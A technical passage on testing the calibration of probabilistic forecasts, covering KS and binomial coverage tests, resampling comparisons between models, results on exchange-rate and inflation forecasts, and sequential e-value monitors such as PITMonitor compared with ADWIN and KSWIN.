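Valentin applies these tests to the 365 regression forecasts of daily high temperature in 2016. The cutoff is 0.071 for the two-sided KS test on the raw PIT values and 0.064 for the one-sided test on the folded values. Valentin runs the tests once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of two points.

| Test | No tolerance | Two points |
|---|---|---|
| KS on raw PIT values | rejects (p = 0.001) | rejects |
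| Binomial tests at 18 levels, Bonferroni correction | rejects | accepts |
| One-sided KS on folded PIT values | accepts | accepts |

Valentin attributes the first row to a small bias and the second to a harmless shortfall that is significant only because of the sample size. Both explanations are doubtful. The average forecast, 16.9 °C, matched the average outcome to a tenth of a degree. A p-value of 0.001 implies a KS distance of about 0.10. With an average forecast standard deviation of 3.2 °C, a uniform shift would have to be about 0.8 °C to produce that distance. Skewed errors are a more likely cause, because their mean can be zero while their median is well away from zero.

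The shortfall in coverage was not tiny either. With 365 outcomes and 18 levels, the strict binomial test rejects only if observed coverage is nearly five points low at the 90% level or about three and a half points low at the 95% level. The tolerant test accepts observed coverage as low as 83% at the 90% level, which a safety engineer who reads "passes with a 2% tolerance" would probably not expect.

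### Comparing models

The KS distance depends on the sample size, so a comparison of models must use the same outcomes for all of them. Each distance also needs an interval. For independent outcomes, the simplest approximate 95% interval is the distance plus or minus 1.36/√n, because the sample and long-run distances cannot differ by more than the largest gap between the sample and long-run CDFs. With 100 outcomes the interval is ±0.136, which is too wide to distinguish most models.

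Resampling gives a sharper comparison, because two models tested on the same outcomes share much of their chance variation.

1. Draw n cases with replacement, keeping each outcome together with the forecasts of both models.
2. Compute the difference between the models in coverage, interval score or CRPS.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the differences.

If neighbouring outcomes are dependent, the analyst should resample blocks of consecutive cases. Resampling tends to inflate the KS distance because it adds chance variation to that already in the sample. For a calibrated forecaster with 100 outcomes, the resampled distances average about 0.12, compared with 0.087 for the original samples.

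Resampling forecast–outcome pairs can also give intervals for the calibration measures in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), whose rainfall example shows that a set of p-values can leave calibration unclear. For forecasts based on a generalised extreme value distribution, the paper tests separately whether the probability of exceeding a threshold is right (a binomial test) and whether the amounts above the threshold follow the forecast (a KS test). At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, the binomial p-values are 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04, and the KS p-values are 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83. As the threshold rises, the forecasts seem to get worse by the binomial test and better by the KS test, but part of the KS improvement may be a loss of power, because fewer outcomes exceed a higher threshold.

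Even on the same outcomes, the model with the smaller KS distance can be the worse forecaster. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* compares two ways of combining exchange-rate models: a linear pool, which averages the models' distributions with changing weights, and Bayesian predictive synthesis, which also learns the models' biases. For the Norwegian krone, the pool had a KS distance of 0.037 and the synthesis 0.066. But the pool's 90% intervals covered 87.4% of outcomes and the synthesis's covered 91.9%, and the synthesis had the better log score. In the paper's inflation forecasts, recalibrating the synthesis with a fixed spline cut its KS distance from 0.119 to 0.069 but made its log score significantly worse, by 0.107 per quarter. Ranking the two versions by KS distance would favor the recalibrated one, so a table of KS distances should also include a proper score,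 such as the log score.

### Six tests on exchange rates and inflation

The same paper shows how often calibration tests disagree. A pool of 32 models forecasts the monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar one month ahead, using data from June 1990 to July 2020. A pool of four models forecasts quarterly US inflation one quarter ahead, using data from 1961 to 2014. The paper applies six tests at the 5% level. The KS, Anderson–Darling and chi-squared tests check uniformity, the Doornik–Hansen test checks shape, and the Ljung–Box and Berkowitz tests look for dependence.

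| Currency pool | Tests passed, of six |
|---|---|
| New Zealand dollar, Swedish krona | 6 |
| Australian dollar, Canadian dollar, euro, Norwegian krone | 5 |
| Swiss franc, pound sterling | 4 |
| Japanese yen | 2 |

The KS test did not reject calibration for any of the nine currencies. The other five tests produced 12 rejections, four of them for the yen. If all nine pools were calibrated, the 54 tests would produce two or three rejections on average. A paper that reported only the KS test would have described the yen pool as calibrated.

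For inflation, the pool failed every test except Doornik–Hansen. That test examines only the shape of the PIT values after a transformation to the normal scale, and the pool's main fault was that it predicted inflation too high, which shifts the values without changing their shape much. All six recalibration methods in the paper then failed only the Ljung–Box test. The Berkowitz test checks for dependence only between neighbouring quarters, while Ljung–Box covers four lags, so the remaining dependence may be at longer lags. The paper gets the same results for 12 settings of the pool's weights, but the 12 pools combine the same four models and are tested on the same outcomes, so this is far from 12 independent confirmations.

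In the inflation data, the test result also changed with the sample size. Over the full 150 quarters, the pool's KS distance was 0.132 and the test rejected the pool. Over the last 100 quarters, the distance was nearly the same, at 0.118, but the test did not reject it.

The paper gives another measure of whether miscalibration is worth correcting, the largest average gain in log score that recalibration could bring. A recalibration map multiplies the forecast density at the outcome by the map's slope at the PIT value, so the gain in log score is the logarithm of that slope. The average gain is largest when the slope equals the true density of the PIT values. This maximum is 0.0009 per forecast when outcomes are spread 3% wider than forecast, and 0.038 when they are spread 20% wider. In practice the map must be estimated, which can lower the log score. A fixed spline fitted to past PIT values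 lowered it by about 0.04 per month for the Canadian dollar and Norwegian krone pools, and no method improved any currency pool's log score significantly at the 5% level.

### Checking as outcomes arrive

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after one year. If she looks after six months, sees a strong bias and tests at once, the p-value is invalid because her choice of sample size depended on the data. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half, and the PIT values for the full year may look uniform.

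A fixed cutoff fails under repeated checking because each look is another chance for a false alarm. For one row of a coverage table, five equally spaced looks at the accumulating data raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With enough looks, the rate approaches 100%. Even for a calibrated forecaster, √n·D eventually exceeds 1.36, or any other constant, as n grows. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, writes that someone who checks daily at the 5% level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. That is true if each day's test uses only new data, but if each test uses all the data so far, the chance is a little under half.

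E-values avoid this, and Grob and colleagues demonstrate their use for overlapping forecasts. Valentin gives a simple version for coverage. An analyst who suspects that 90% intervals really cover only 83% of outcomes starts with 1, then multiplies by 0.83/0.90 ≈ 0.92 after each outcome inside its interval and by 0.17/0.10 = 1.7 after each miss. If coverage is 90% given everything seen so far, the average factor is 0.9 × (0.83/0.90) + 0.1 × (0.17/0.10) = 1, so the product is an e-value. By Ville's inequality (1939), the analyst can check the product after every outcome and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Six misses in a row from the start are enough to raise the alarm.

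The choice of suspected coverage implicitly sets how large a deviation the monitor tolerates. If true coverage is 83%, the product grows by about 2.3% per outcome and reaches 20 after roughly 130 outcomes. If true coverage is above 86.8%, the product tends to shrink, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. Arnold and colleagues learn the alternative from earlier PIT values instead of fixing it in advance. For ensemble forecasts, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes the same approach with ranks, fitting a beta-binomial distribution to earlier ranks.

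On the 2016 temperature forecasts, Valentin's monitor of the 90% intervals rose above 20 sometime between days 100 and 150, after a run of misses, and later fell back. The alarm remains valid despite the fall because the guarantee covers the first crossing. In a second experiment, a robot's position estimates ignored a slow drift in its motion. Within 500 steps, the monitor raised an alarm in none of 20 runs at half the baseline drift, 3 of 20 at the baseline and 9 of 20 at double the baseline.

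Farran's PITMonitor tests for a change in calibration rather than for miscalibration itself. It ranks each new PIT value among all those so far. While the PIT distribution stays the same, whatever its shape, all ranks are equally likely, and an e-value accumulates evidence that they are not. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after.

| Detector | False alarms before the change | Mean delay, sudden change | Mean delay, gradual change | Mean delay, change spreading from a small region |
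|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 172 | 656 |

Repeated testing can cause many false alarms. KSWIN, which repeatedly applies a KS test to a sliding window, gave a false alarm in 97% of streams, so its short detection delays were measured only on the few remaining streams. ADWIN, which adapts the length of its window, was faster than PITMonitor and gave fewer false alarms here, but it has no guarantee on false alarms when monitoring has no end date.

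PITMonitor does not flag a forecaster that has been overconfident by the same amount since the first day, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves. It also loses sensitivity after a change, because the new PIT values join the ranking and soon stop standing out. An analyst who also needs to know whether the forecasts are calibrated should run a coverage or PIT e-value alongside it and split the 5% between the two.
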